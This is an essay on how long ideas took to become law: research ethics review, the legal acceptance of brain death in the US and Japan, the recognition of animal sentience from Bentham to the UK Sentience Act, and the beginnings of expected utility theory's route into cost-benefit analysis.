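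The indirect evidence is discouraging. Fons-Martinez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant improvement over recent decades in how well participants understand any element of what they consent to. Reviewing consent procedures is one of a board's main jobs, so this counts against boards, though it is only weak evidence about whether they prevent the worst studies. A study like Tuskegee might now never be proposed, and no statistic would record that. There is also no good comparison group, because the rules began to cover most American medical research at about the same time.

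### How long did it take?

Three pairs of dates give these lags for research ethics:

| Start date | Endpoint | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Prussian directive on consent, 1900 | US regulations, 1974 | 74 years |
| Nuremberg Code, 1947 | US regulations, 1974 | 27 years |
| *Belmont Report*, 1979 | Common Rule, 1991 | 12 years |

The 74-year figure is hard to defend as an uptake lag, because there is little sign that American officials drew on the Prussian directive. The 12-year figure depends on counting the Common Rule as the adoption of Belmont's principles, although it largely extended rules that already existed. If the lag is measured to the 1974 regulations instead, it is minus five years, because those regulations came before the Belmont Report.

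For consent, 27 years is the most reasonable of these figures, and the last two of those years followed the exposure of Tuskegee. Committee review spread faster, taking 13 years to go from NIH's own hospital to every institution with a Public Health Service grant. Both figures measure the time to official adoption. If the endpoint is instead evidence that participants are better protected, it is still unclear whether review boards have reached it, 52 years after the first regulations.

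## Why was brain death accepted so quickly?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, nobody had to decide whether life depended on the heart or the brain, because neither worked for long without the other. The brainstem, at the base of the brain, signals the chest muscles to draw in air. If it fails, breathing stops, and the heart soon stops for lack of oxygen. If the heart fails first, the brain loses its blood supply and stops working within minutes.

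Mechanical ventilators can keep the heart beating after the whole brain has stopped working, according to *Defining Death* (1981), a report by the President's Commission, a federal ethics commission. The heart generates its own beat, so it needs oxygen but not signals from the brain. An injured brain typically swells inside the skull until the pressure there exceeds the patient's blood pressure and no more blood can enter. After ten to fifteen minutes without blood, the whole brain stops working, but the patient's chest still rises and falls and the skin stays warm.

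In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in this state, which they called *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma". Autopsies showed extensive destruction of the brain. But Mollaret and Goulon did not propose that doctors treat the condition as death.

In August 1968, a Harvard committee proposed that patients whose brains had permanently stopped working be considered dead. Its chairman was Henry Beecher, the anaesthetist who had exposed unethical research two years earlier. Under the committee's criteria, the patient didn't respond even to intense pain, didn't move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes. The committee recommended confirming the diagnosis with an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, which should be flat. Doctors also had to rule out drugs and extreme cold, which can temporarily produce the same signs, and repeat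 the tests at least 24 hours later.

The committee offered little argument about what death is. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, finds that the committee's main stated reasons were practical: the burden on patients and families and the cost to hospitals.

### From one state to half of them

The transplant programme at the University of Kansas Medical Center asked for the 1970 Kansas statute. Three years earlier, the state's supreme court had reaffirmed the old rule that a person was alive until all vital functions had stopped, even if a machine was maintaining them. Loren Taylor, who drafted the statute, wanted to protect doctors from that rule. A doctor in the legislature proposed the bill, and it passed with little debate.

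Transplant surgeons had good reason to worry about legal liability. In May 1968, three months before the Harvard report, surgeons at the Medical College of Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he reached the hospital. His family hadn't consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won the case, *Tucker v. Lower*, in 1972, on the ground that Tucker was already dead because his brain had stopped working. Virginia passed its own statute recognising brain death the following year.

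Beecher himself opposed defining death by statute. He thought medicine was changing too fast for legislators to set a fixed definition, and he feared the "crippling power of the courts".

The Kansas law was also clumsy. It gave two definitions of death, one for the heart and lungs and one for the brain, and mentioned organ removal only in the second. Critics thought this looked like a more lenient definition for organ donors. In 1972 the lawyer Alexander Capron and the physician Leon Kass proposed a shorter law that didn't mention transplants and used the brain standard only when a ventilator made the traditional one unusable. They argued that legislators should state a general standard, such as the irreversible loss of brain function, and leave the choice of tests to doctors, and that the law didn't need to settle what death ultimately is.

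Other model laws followed, and states adopted different ones or wrote their own. Connecticut's version recognized brain death only for organ donors. In February 1981 doctors there found that a patient named Melanie Bacchiochi had lost all brain function, but her physician wouldn't switch off the ventilator because she wasn't a donor and might still be legally alive.

By then a common text existed. In May 1980 Capron, now executive director of the President's Commission, had met representatives of the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states. They agreed on what became the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The Uniform Law Commission approved it that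 August. The President's Commission did not publish the full justification until July 1981.

The enactment dates in the Commission's appendix give these running totals:

| Year | States with a brain-death statute |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 1 |
| 1972 | 2 |
| 1973 | 4 |
| 1974 | 6 |
| 1975 | 11 or 12 |
| 1976 | 15 |
| 1977 | 18 |
| 1978 | 19 |
| 1979 | 25 |
| 1980 | 26 |
| July 1981 | 27 |

The 1975 figure is uncertain because the appendix gives no year for Michigan's statute. Mukai, Josephs and Nakasone (1977), in a study for the Hawaii legislature, also counted fifteen states by January 1977.

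Kansas therefore had the shortest lag of the fifty states, at two years. Half the states had a statute by 1979, so the median lag was eleven years. Statute dates slightly understate how fast the law changed, because some courts accepted brain death before their states had statutes. The highest court in Massachusetts, for example, did so in a 1977 murder case. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States*, a 2019 article on revising the Uniform Act, reports that most states adopted the act between 1981 and 1990 and that the whole country now recognizes brain death.

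### Why officials couldn't wait

Hospitals had to decide every day what to do with these patients. In the Commission's survey, four large hospitals each saw two to four new cases a month. Each patient occupied an intensive-care bed that someone with a chance of recovery might need. In one Florida case, a medical examiner told a judge that a family was paying $2,000 a day to keep a dead body in intensive care.

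Doctors took a legal risk if they switched off a living patient's ventilator, but not if the patient was already dead. American law had no settled procedure for withdrawing life support until 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, that a guardian could have it withdrawn. Defendants in murder trials were also arguing that the victim had died because doctors turned off the ventilator. Courts nearly always rejected this defence, but to do so, some had to decide when death occurred.

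Interest in transplants explains the first law, in 1970, better than the later ones. The Commission acknowledged that this interest had spurred legislators at first. But only six of the 36 patients in its survey whom doctors declared dead by brain criteria became donors, which shows that by 1980 doctors mostly made the diagnosis for other reasons.

The change also affected few deaths. The Commission estimated that only about 8 percent of the patients who died at the four hospitals could have been declared dead by the brain standard before their hearts stopped. Doctors would still declare everyone else dead by the old standard, which the new laws usually kept.

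The likely opponents didn't object much either. Pope Pius XII had said in 1957 that defining the moment of death was a matter for doctors. Some leaders of the American right-to-life movement supported brain-death laws because they thought a clear line between the dead and the dying would reduce the pressure to legalize euthanasia.

### Japan took 29 years

Japan had ventilators too, and the surgeon Juro Wada performed a heart transplant in Sapporo in August 1968. The recipient died within three months, critics questioned whether the donor had really been dead, and prosecutors investigated Wada before dropping the case. Parliament didn't pass a law allowing surgeons to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, 29 years after the Harvard report.

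*Death pluralism* (Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias, 2023) notes that scholars have cited cultural and religious traditions to explain the reluctance in Japan and China. The Wada affair probably mattered too, because it gave people a reason to distrust the doctors who would diagnose brain death. These causes are hard to separate, but the reluctance in both countries rules out the simplest explanation of why the United States accepted brain death so quickly, which is that ventilators forced every country to decide at once. The Japanese case also shows that a scandal can delay an idea as well as bring it into use.

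Japan's eventual law lets a person choose, in agreement with their family, whether doctors use the heart-lung standard or the brain standard to determine their death. Most legal systems allow no such choice, although Israel and New Jersey let families object on religious grounds.

### What philosophers thought death was

Philosophers and doctors argued about the nature of death throughout the 1970s, as the statutes spread. The *whole-brain* view was closest to the new laws. The neurologist James Bernat, the psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert published an influential defence of it in 1981. They held that a human being dies when the organism stops functioning as a whole, even if some of its parts survive. In their view, the brain coordinates the parts, so once the whole brain has stopped, the ventilator is supporting a collection of organs rather than a living person.

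Critics replied that people also need a liver and skin to survive, so the brain isn't unique. They argued that nobody calls a patient dead when a machine replaces the heart during surgery, so perhaps a ventilator and drugs can replace the brainstem. On this view, a brain-dead patient is dying but not yet dead. The Commission answered that a ventilator does the work of the chest muscles but doesn't replace most of what the brainstem does. It compared the patient to a decapitated body with machines maintaining its breathing and blood flow, which few people would call alive.

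The philosopher Robert Veatch thought the whole-brain view required too much before a person could be declared dead. He argued that consciousness is the essential feature of a human being, so a person dies when the capacity for it is permanently gone, even if the brainstem still works. This *higher-brain* view gives a clear reason for treating the brain differently from the liver, but it implies that someone in a permanent vegetative state is dead. Quinlan was still breathing on her own five years after doctors removed her ventilator, and the Commission wasn't willing to say that she was dead and could be buried.

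Veatch's critics had other objections. Richard Roelofs pointed out that a frog without its higher brain is plainly alive, and asked why humans should be different. Elizabeth Linehan argued that nobody can be sure consciousness has gone while part of the brain still works, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living person. Better tests could weaken Linehan's objection, which is mainly about the risk of error, but not Roelofs's, which is about what kind of thing dies.

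Others rejected brain death altogether. The neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued in 1979 that a brain can stop functioning without being destroyed, and that only destruction proves function can't return. The Commission replied that doctors using the traditional standard had never waited for the heart to be destroyed before declaring death, and it likened Byrne's position to an eighteenth-century proposal that doctors wait for the body to rot.

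### A law without a theory

The commissioners heard from people on several sides, including Veatch and one of Byrne's co-authors. Another witness, the philosopher Daniel Wikler, defended a version of the higher-brain view but told them they could agree on a policy without agreeing on the concept. They took this advice, writing that "philosophical refinement beyond a certain point may not be necessary" and warning that writing a basic concept of death into law would lead down "arcane philosophical paths".

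They looked for a case on which the main theories agreed. A patient who has lost all brain function has lost both the coordination that Bernat cared about and the consciousness that Veatch cared about. This patient is dead under both theories, so the Commission could recommend the standard without choosing between them.

Some Orthodox Jews, however, reject brain death because they hold that a person is alive while blood still flows. Two rabbis who taught at Yeshiva University gave the Commission opposite readings of Jewish law. The Commission answered that the statute wouldn't force anyone to give up a belief. That was true, but doctors could still declare a believer's relative dead.

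The Commission was less neutral than its method suggests. It preferred the whole-brain view, rejected the higher-brain view as a basis for law, and admitted that treating the brain as more central than other organs was a choice. It also relied on the medical claim that an adult's heart usually stops within two to ten days after the brain does, even with intensive care. That claim made it easier to believe that a body whose brain had died had already stopped working as a whole.

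Bernat, Culver and Gert objected in 1982 that the Uniform Act listed two standards without explaining how they were related. They wanted a single standard, the loss of all brain functions, which doctors could establish by checking the heart and lungs unless a machine was supporting the patient. Canada's Law Reform Commission had proposed a law of this kind in 1981. Bernat reports in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023) that only Manitoba adopted it, while most American states adopted the vaguer Uniform Act. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it fits the Commission's view that a law that took fewer philosophical positions would be easier to pass.

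### The failed revision

Some of the medical claims turned out to be wrong. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and others gathered evidence that bodies can survive much longer after brain death than the Commission thought. In 2013 doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to such a declaration, and her body survived on a ventilator until 2018. Some experts think the doctors misdiagnosed her. Even so, for over four years she was legally dead in one state and alive in another, a conflict the Uniform Act was meant to prevent.

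By 2008 a later advisory group, the President's Council on Bioethics, had already accepted that brain-dead bodies can heal wounds, fight infection and maintain their temperature. Verheijde, Rady and Potts (2018), who oppose treating brain death as death, describe in *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* how the council dropped the claim that the brain integrates the body but kept the conclusion that brain-dead patients are dead. The council argued instead that a living organism must actively engage with its surroundings, which an unconscious patient with no drive to breathe no longer does. Shewmon replied that some conscious patients with brainstem damage also lack that drive. This is a strong objection to treating breathing as essential to life, though the council applied its test only to unconscious patients.

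The act's wording also caused problems. The act requires the loss of *all* brain functions, but up to half of patients who meet the standard tests still have a working hypothalamus, which releases hormones that help the body retain water. *What Should We Do About the Mismatch Between Legal Criteria for Death* (Robbins and Bernat, 2020) warned that this gap between the law and the tests could undermine public trust. Closing it would mean either loosening the law or making the tests stricter, and stricter tests would reduce the supply of organs.

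Another problem was the word "irreversible". When a donor's heart stops, doctors may be able to restart it but have agreed not to try. The loss is then permanent, but not strictly irreversible. Capron later told Bernat that the drafters hadn't noticed the difference.

The Uniform Law Commission set out to revise the act in 2020, according to Clinton, or 2021, according to Bernat. Its drafting committee refused to remove the brain standard but considered letting families opt out. In 2023 it paused the work indefinitely, saying it hoped that "mid-level principles will become apparent". The 1980 act remains law in 37 states.

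Clinton blames the act's drafters in 1980, who left the underlying disagreements unresolved so that every state could accept the same law. She concludes that a successful revision needs a firmer philosophical basis. A commentary on her article, *The Enigma of Brain Death*, puts more weight on the science, attributing the deadlock to the discovery that a body can live for years after brain death, which contradicted the act's original rationale.

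If the commentary is right, a clearer theory in 1980 might have made things worse. The theory at the time was that the brain holds the body together. If legislators had written it into the statutes, Shewmon's evidence would have threatened the law itself. Because they hadn't, the council could replace the rationale in 2008 without any state having to change its law. The hypothalamus problem also came from demanding too much of the tests, not from avoiding philosophy. Clinton's diagnosis better fits the dispute over families' objections, because that dispute is about whose idea of death should count, which scans and autopsies can't settle.

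When Bernat lectures on brain death, nearly all neurologists accept it, while philosophers mostly criticize it. American doctors accepted brain death within about thirteen years, judging by the consensus the Commission reported in 1981, but philosophers still dispute it after 58 years. The public is also divided. In an Australian survey cited by Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues, about 30 percent of people doubted or denied that a brain-dead patient was dead.

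## Why did legal recognition of animal sentience take two centuries?

Jeremy Bentham's argument about animals takes up part of one footnote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He asked why the law treated animals as mere things. He argued that a lack of reason or speech couldn't justify this, because a grown horse or dog reasons and communicates better than a month-old baby, and nobody thinks that people may torment babies. He concluded that the right question was "Can they suffer?"

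Bentham's conclusion was narrower than people who quote him often assume. He saw nothing wrong with eating animals, because he thought they don't dread death in advance and usually die faster at a butcher's hands than they would in nature. But he objected to tormenting them and hoped the law would one day forbid it.

### What was new in 1789

Most people already believed that animals feel pain before Bentham wrote about it. Rowan, D'Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Animal sentience*, find the belief in Montaigne, Shakespeare and other Renaissance writers. They also describe a line of philosophers, from Aristotle through Descartes to Kant, who rejected it. That is unfair to at least Aristotle, who thought perception separated animals from plants, and scholars still argue about what Descartes believed. Most philosophers in this tradition accepted that animals feel something, but thought a creature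 also had to be able to reason to matter morally in its own right.

Some cruelty to animals was already illegal. In 1635 the Irish Parliament banned tying ploughs to horses' tails and pulling the wool off live sheep, and gave cruelty as one of its reasons. The Massachusetts colonists banned cruelty to domestic animals in 1641.

Rousseau anticipated Bentham's test in 1755, when he wrote that people have a duty not to mistreat animals needlessly because animals are sentient, whether or not they are rational. But 1789, the year of Bentham's test, is the better start date because the later animal movement mostly quoted Bentham. Starting from Rousseau would add 34 years to every lag measured from Bentham.

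Philosophers still disagree about Bentham's test, which is whether a being can suffer. Kant held that people have no duties to animals themselves, and should avoid cruelty to them because it makes people crueller to each other. The contemporary philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended the view that morality consists of the rules rational agents would agree on. Animals get no direct protection under this view because they can't take part in the agreement. Bentham's example of the baby is a problem for both views, because a baby can't reason or make agreements either. Carruthers replies that rules leaving out some humans would be unstable and easy to abuse. That may be true, but it makes the case for protecting babies depend on the effects on other people.

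At least three legal changes followed Bentham's footnote, and their lags are very different:

| Legal change | Start date | Endpoint | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national law against cruelty | Bentham, 1789 | Martin's Act, 1822 | 33 years |
| Welfare rules for factory farms | Harrison's *Animal Machines*, 1964 | British farm welfare law, 1968 | 4 years |
| Explicit recognition of sentience | Bentham, 1789 | EU protocol, 1997 | 208 years |
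| | | EU treaty article in force, 2009 | 220 years |
| | | UK Sentience Act, 2022 | 233 years |

### Martin's Act

In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to cruelly beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep, with a fine of up to five pounds. Richard Martin, an Irish MP, sponsored the bill after attempts by other members, starting in 1800, had failed. The act left out dogs and cats, and courts decided that "cattle" didn't include bulls, so bull-baiting stayed legal until 1835. Martin brought some of the prosecutions himself. In 1824 he helped found the society that became the RSPCA, which paid inspectors to bring more prosecutions.

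Martin's Act didn't need to mention sentience, because "Don't be cruel to animals" is a mid-level principle that people can support for different reasons. A follower of Bentham could support it for the horse's sake, a Kantian for the sake of the driver's character, and a Christian because God expects mercy. Kotzmann (2020), in *Recognising the Sentience of Animals in Law*, points out that Australia's cruelty laws already recognise sentience implicitly, since they forbid acts that make animals suffer. The same is true of Martin's Act, so British legislators had relied on animal sentience for two hundred years before they formally recognised it.

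Laws of this kind usually forbid only "unnecessary" suffering, and people decide what is necessary. Kotzmann notes that treatment that would be criminal in one setting may be lawful if the animal produces milk or leather. She examines the law of the Australian Capital Territory, where most cruelty offences don't apply to anyone who follows an approved code of practice, and the codes generally cover farmed animals.

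### The behaviourist interruption

Most nineteenth-century scientists assumed that animals had feelings. In 1839 the vet William Youatt credited animals with emotions, memory and some ability to reason, and wrote as if nobody would disagree. After Darwin, the physiologist George Romanes argued that pleasure and pain had evolved to steer animals towards what benefits them and away from what injures them.

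Behaviourism, the school of psychology John B. Watson founded in 1913, pushed this work aside. Watson thought psychology could be a science only if it studied things outside observers could check, such as stimuli and movements. Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly, so he stopped using words like "sensation" and "emotion". B. F. Skinner was still dismissing feelings as a distraction in 1975. For about sixty years, behaviourists made the question of whether animals feel a bad one for ambitious researchers to work on, even though they hadn't shown that animals feel nothing.

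Rowan and colleagues credit the zoologist Donald Griffin with breaking the pattern through a conference talk in 1975 and a book the next year. *The Sentience Shift in Animal Research* (Browning and Veit, 2022) cites a tenfold rise in publications on animal sentience between 1990 and 2011.

Behaviourism can't explain most of the legal delay, though. It began 124 years after Bentham's footnote, and Britain passed its main farm welfare law while Skinner was at the height of his influence. Behaviourism probably did more to slow the collection of evidence that campaigners and officials later used.

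### Harrison, Brambell and Singer

Ruth Harrison, a British campaigner, published *Animal Machines* in 1964. It described how farmers had moved hens and calves indoors, into cages and crates. The government set up a committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell, which concluded in 1965 that welfare includes an animal's mental state as well as its health, and that anyone assessing welfare must consider evidence about feelings. In 1968 Parliament made it an offence to cause livestock unnecessary pain or distress on a farm.

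Four years is very fast, but Harrison was relying on a moral idea that Parliament had already accepted. She showed readers that this principle, in British law since 1822, applied to farms most of them had never seen.

Most of the scientific methods came later. At first, researchers looked for physical signs of stress. From the 1970s they also let animals choose between two environments, then made the preferred one harder to reach, for instance by putting it behind a weighted door, to see how much the animals wanted it. In a 2000 experiment, lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did and walked better afterwards, which is hard to explain unless being lame hurts.

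Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* also came after the Brambell report, appearing ten years later in 1975. Singer used Bentham's test to reach a stronger conclusion, that equal suffering deserves equal weight whoever feels it. He compared discounting an animal's pain because of its species to racism. If he is right, most factory farming is indefensible, because the animals lose far more than people gain from cheaper meat. No country has written Singer's principle of equal weight into law, so it remains an open case after 51 years. Some advocates want to go further. The legal scholar Gary Francione, for example, argues that animals have a right not to be property, which better cages would not satisfy.

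The 1968 law proved weak. In 1984 Compassion in World Farming, a charity that the dairy farmer Peter Roberts had founded in 1967, took a community of friars to court for keeping veal calves chained by the neck in crates too narrow to turn around in. The charity lost both the case and the appeal. But the case made the front pages, and the government banned the crates from 1990. Another of Harrison's targets, the bare battery cage for hens, stayed legal in Britain until an EU ban took effect in 2012, 48 years after her book.

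### How a small charity changed an EU treaty

In 1988 Roberts noticed that the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty of what became the EU, listed live animals among agricultural products. He decided it should call them sentient beings instead. His charity had seven staff and about 7,000 members, and Britain's large animal welfare societies weren't interested. Smaller groups in other countries translated a petition and collected signatures on paper. By 1991 they had more than a million, the most ever presented to the European Parliament.

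The Parliament endorsed the petition in 1994. The charity also lobbied both main British parties and found Labour more sympathetic. Labour won the election of May 1997, and the following month European leaders meeting in Amsterdam agreed to a protocol on "the welfare of animals as sentient beings". It required governments to "pay full regard" to animal welfare in farming, transport, trade and research policy, while respecting national customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The Lisbon Treaty moved the wording into the main text as Article 13, which took effect in 2009.

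Most of this history comes from Rowan and colleagues, and two of the four have worked for the charity, so they may overstate its role. A French law called animals sentient in 1976, before the protocol that they describe as the first legislation to do so. Dating recognition from that law shortens Bentham's lag to 187 years.

But the protocol came only nine years after Roberts decided to ask for it. Bentham had wanted protection from cruelty, not a statement about animal minds in a treaty, and reformers wanted the same for most of the next two centuries. Recognition therefore took so long mostly because hardly anyone was asking legislators for it, not because they were refusing.

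Britain did refuse once, during Brexit. The government's notes to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) record that ministers opposed amendments to carry Article 13 over into British law, arguing that existing laws already recognised sentience implicitly. The argument was legally reasonable, but it infuriated many people on both sides of the Brexit debate. The government published a draft bill in December 2017, and after more than four years of delay and redrafting the Sentience Act became law on 28 April 2022. The dispute had produced a stronger procedure than Article 13, which has no body to check whether governments comply.

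### Octopuses, crabs and lobsters

The bill covered only vertebrates when the government introduced it in May 2021. The environment department, Defra, had also commissioned a team at the London School of Economics to review the evidence on two groups of invertebrates: cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of science, led the team. It examined more than 300 studies and judged each group of animals against eight criteria:

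1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve cells that detect damage.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It trades harm off against reward. Hermit crabs, for example, will put up with a stronger electric shock before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one.
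6. It protects itself in flexible ways, such as by tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate events with harm, in a way that goes beyond simply getting used to them.
8. It values painkillers when it is injured, as the lame chickens seemed to.

No single criterion proves that an animal feels anything, since a reflex or a simple mechanism could produce several of these results. The team therefore treated the criteria as cumulative. Meeting seven or more with high confidence counted as very strong evidence, and meeting five or six as strong evidence. Octopuses met seven and true crabs met five. The evidence for some other decapods, including shrimps, was weaker, often because few scientists had studied them, but the team still recommended protecting all decapods.

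Birch had argued for this kind of caution in 2017. As Browning and Veit explain, he reasoned that wrongly denying protection to a sentient animal does much more harm than wrongly protecting one that feels nothing. Lawmakers should therefore act on less evidence than a scientist would want before drawing a firm conclusion. His proposed threshold was good experimental evidence of one credible sign of sentience in at least one species of an order, a biological grouping such as the decapods. A sceptic can object that this threshold is too low, or that behaviour can never settle whether an animal is sentient. Some biologists still doubt that even fish feel pain, because fish brains lack the structures that seem to produce it in humans.

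The team published its review in November 2021. The government amended the bill the same month, and the act passed five months later. The lag from Birch's 2017 paper to the act was five years. Browning and Veit call the review a "rare but excellent example" of philosophers influencing policy, although Browning was on the team. Whether philosophers cause such changes in general is a harder question. It helped that a suitable bill was already before Parliament and that the change imposed little burden. When announcing it, the government assured fishermen and restaurants that they wouldn't be directly affected.

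### What recognition requires

The act set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which can examine any UK government policy, but not those of the devolved governments. The committee reports on whether ministers have properly considered a policy's effects on animals, and the responsible minister must answer in Parliament within three months (Defra, 2026). A minister can answer that the government considered the animals and went ahead regardless. Rowan and colleagues report that the government chose this design partly to keep disputes about animal welfare out of the courts.

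The act also left older laws as they were. In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026) compared the definitions in force. Those in five of the laws cover these animals:

| Law | Fish | Octopuses and squid | Crabs and lobsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | No | No |
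| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations 2007 | No | No | No |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | No | No | No |

A British scientist can therefore do painful experiments on a lobster without the licence or ethical review that the same work on a fish would require. People who aren't vets can diagnose disease in farmed fish and anaesthetise them every week. The Animal Sentience Committee found no scientific justification for the differences and recommended using the Sentience Act's definition throughout. Ministers can already extend the Animal Welfare Act to invertebrates by regulation, without a new statute. But they didn't have to reply to the committee's opinion. The committee told a parliamentary committee in February that the opinion wasn't a formal report, so the three-month rule didn't apply (Animal Sentience Committee, 2026).

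A group of 126 academics and professionals supported the recommendation in an open letter sent to ministers on 26 November 2026 (reproduced in full in Veit 2026, *Breaking News*). They also asked for a regular procedure for deciding when new evidence should trigger a review of another group of animals. Ministers have the power to add animals to the Sentience Act, but nobody has the job of checking whether they should. The signatories were thinking mainly of insects, which farmers now raise for food and animal feed. They cited the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a 2024 statement signed by nearly 600 academics, which states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects are sentient. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only about 35 percent of philosophers thought that flies are conscious, compared with about 65 percent for fish and 89 percent for cats.

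The law may do little even for animals it fully covers. *Putting Animals Back into the Animal Welfare Act* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) reports that two campaign groups complained to Defra in February 2026 that the Animal Welfare Act's ban on "unnecessary suffering" is still interpreted too permissively.

Mexico has just gone through a similar process. A constitutional reform in late 2024 gave its Congress 180 days to pass a general animal welfare law (Publimetro, 2024), but Congress missed the deadline by more than a year. The Chamber of Deputies passed the law on 18 November 2026 with 470 votes in favour and sent it to the president for publication. According to *Diputados aprueban nueva Ley de Bienestar Animal; endurece reglas de venta* (Castellanos, 2026), the law recognises animals as sentient and requires their keepers to give them enough food and water. But it leaves bullfights and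 cockfights for each state to regulate. Diario de Yucatán's *Nueva ley de bienestar animal deja en manos de los estados regular* (2026) reports that the bullfighting industry sees this as a chance to bring some events back.

Rowan and colleagues found little evidence that declarations of sentience anywhere had done much to change other laws or how people treat animals, and they couldn't attribute any specific improvement in the EU to Article 13. Their finding deserves some weight because two of them had worked for the charity that campaigned for the article's wording. They still think the wording helps campaigners, because officials can no longer dismiss animal welfare as irrelevant.

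Meanwhile, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the number of land animals slaughtered for food each year has risen from about eight billion in 1961 to more than eighty billion now, mostly chickens. The human population grew by a factor of about 2.6 over the same period, so the number slaughtered per person roughly quadrupled. Higher incomes and cheap chicken explain much of this increase, which would probably have happened without the welfare laws too. Some of those laws improved conditions for each animal, but a hen in a better cage may still suffer, and there are now many more hens.

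## How did expected utility theory reach government cost-benefit analysis?

American regulators routinely do calculations that resemble those of expected utility theory, under presidential orders that never mention the theory. This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the laws on animal sentience, which state a principle but leave officials free to do little about it. The regulators' calculations are part of cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the costs and benefits of a proposed rule in money and compares the totals. Most of the method came from work on bridges and dams, and expected utility theory contributed less than its fame suggests.

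### Bernoulli's gamble

The *expected utility* of an option is calculated like the expected values in Newcomb's problem, but with utilities in place of sums of money:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, x₁, and u(x₁) is that outcome's *utility*, a number that measures how much the person values it. According to the theory, the person should choose the option with the highest total.

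The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utility in 1738 because the older rule, averaging the money itself, seemed to lead to bad choices. In Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a very poor man has a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He explained that an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. He assumed that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth.

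If you have 100 ducats and bet 50 of them on a coin toss, you'll end up with either 50 or 150. The average is 100, so the bet is fair in money terms, but its expected utility is ½ × ln 50 + ½ × ln 150 = 4.46. Keeping your money gives ln 100 = 4.61, so you are better off refusing. Taking the bet is as bad for you as losing about 13 ducats, while for someone with 200 ducats the same 50-ducat bet is only as bad as losing about 6.

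Bernoulli also worked out when a merchant should insure a ship's cargo. In his example, a merchant in St Petersburg is expecting goods worth 10,000 rubles, 5 in 100 ships sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. Although the average loss is only 500 rubles, the merchant should buy the insurance unless he has more than about 5,043 rubles of other wealth. Anyone with at least 14,243 rubles can sensibly sell it to him. Merchants had been buying such insurance for centuries without the theory.

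### What the theorems prove

Bernoulli assumed that people should average utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four:

1. The person can compare any two lotteries.
2. If they like C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, they like C at least as much as A.
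3. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. If they like B at least as much as A, this doesn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing. This is the *independence* condition.

The theorem is that a person meets all four conditions exactly when we can assign utilities to outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof also shows how to measure these utilities. Suppose you would most like a holiday in Cardiff and least like one in Amsterdam. If a holiday in Bangkok is exactly as good to you as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up your utility scale.

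Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices meet a longer list of conditions acts as if they assigned a definite probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and maximized expected utility. The basic idea is that if you would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, you must think rain is more likely. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926 without a full proof.

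Neither theorem shows that anyone ought to maximize expected utility unless we also assume that rational people meet its conditions. Each person's utilities also have their own scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit, so it makes no sense to ask whether a holiday in Cardiff gives you more utility than it gives your neighbour. Governments therefore needed another method for weighing gains to some people against losses to others.

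### Bridges, dams and the compensation test

In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit argued that a bridge is worth the most that people would pay to use it, which is usually more than the tolls they pay. Suppose three people would pay 5, 3 and 1 francs to cross. With a toll of 3 francs, two of them cross and the owner collects 6 francs, but the crossings are worth 8. If crossing were free, all three would cross and the crossings would be worth 9 francs.

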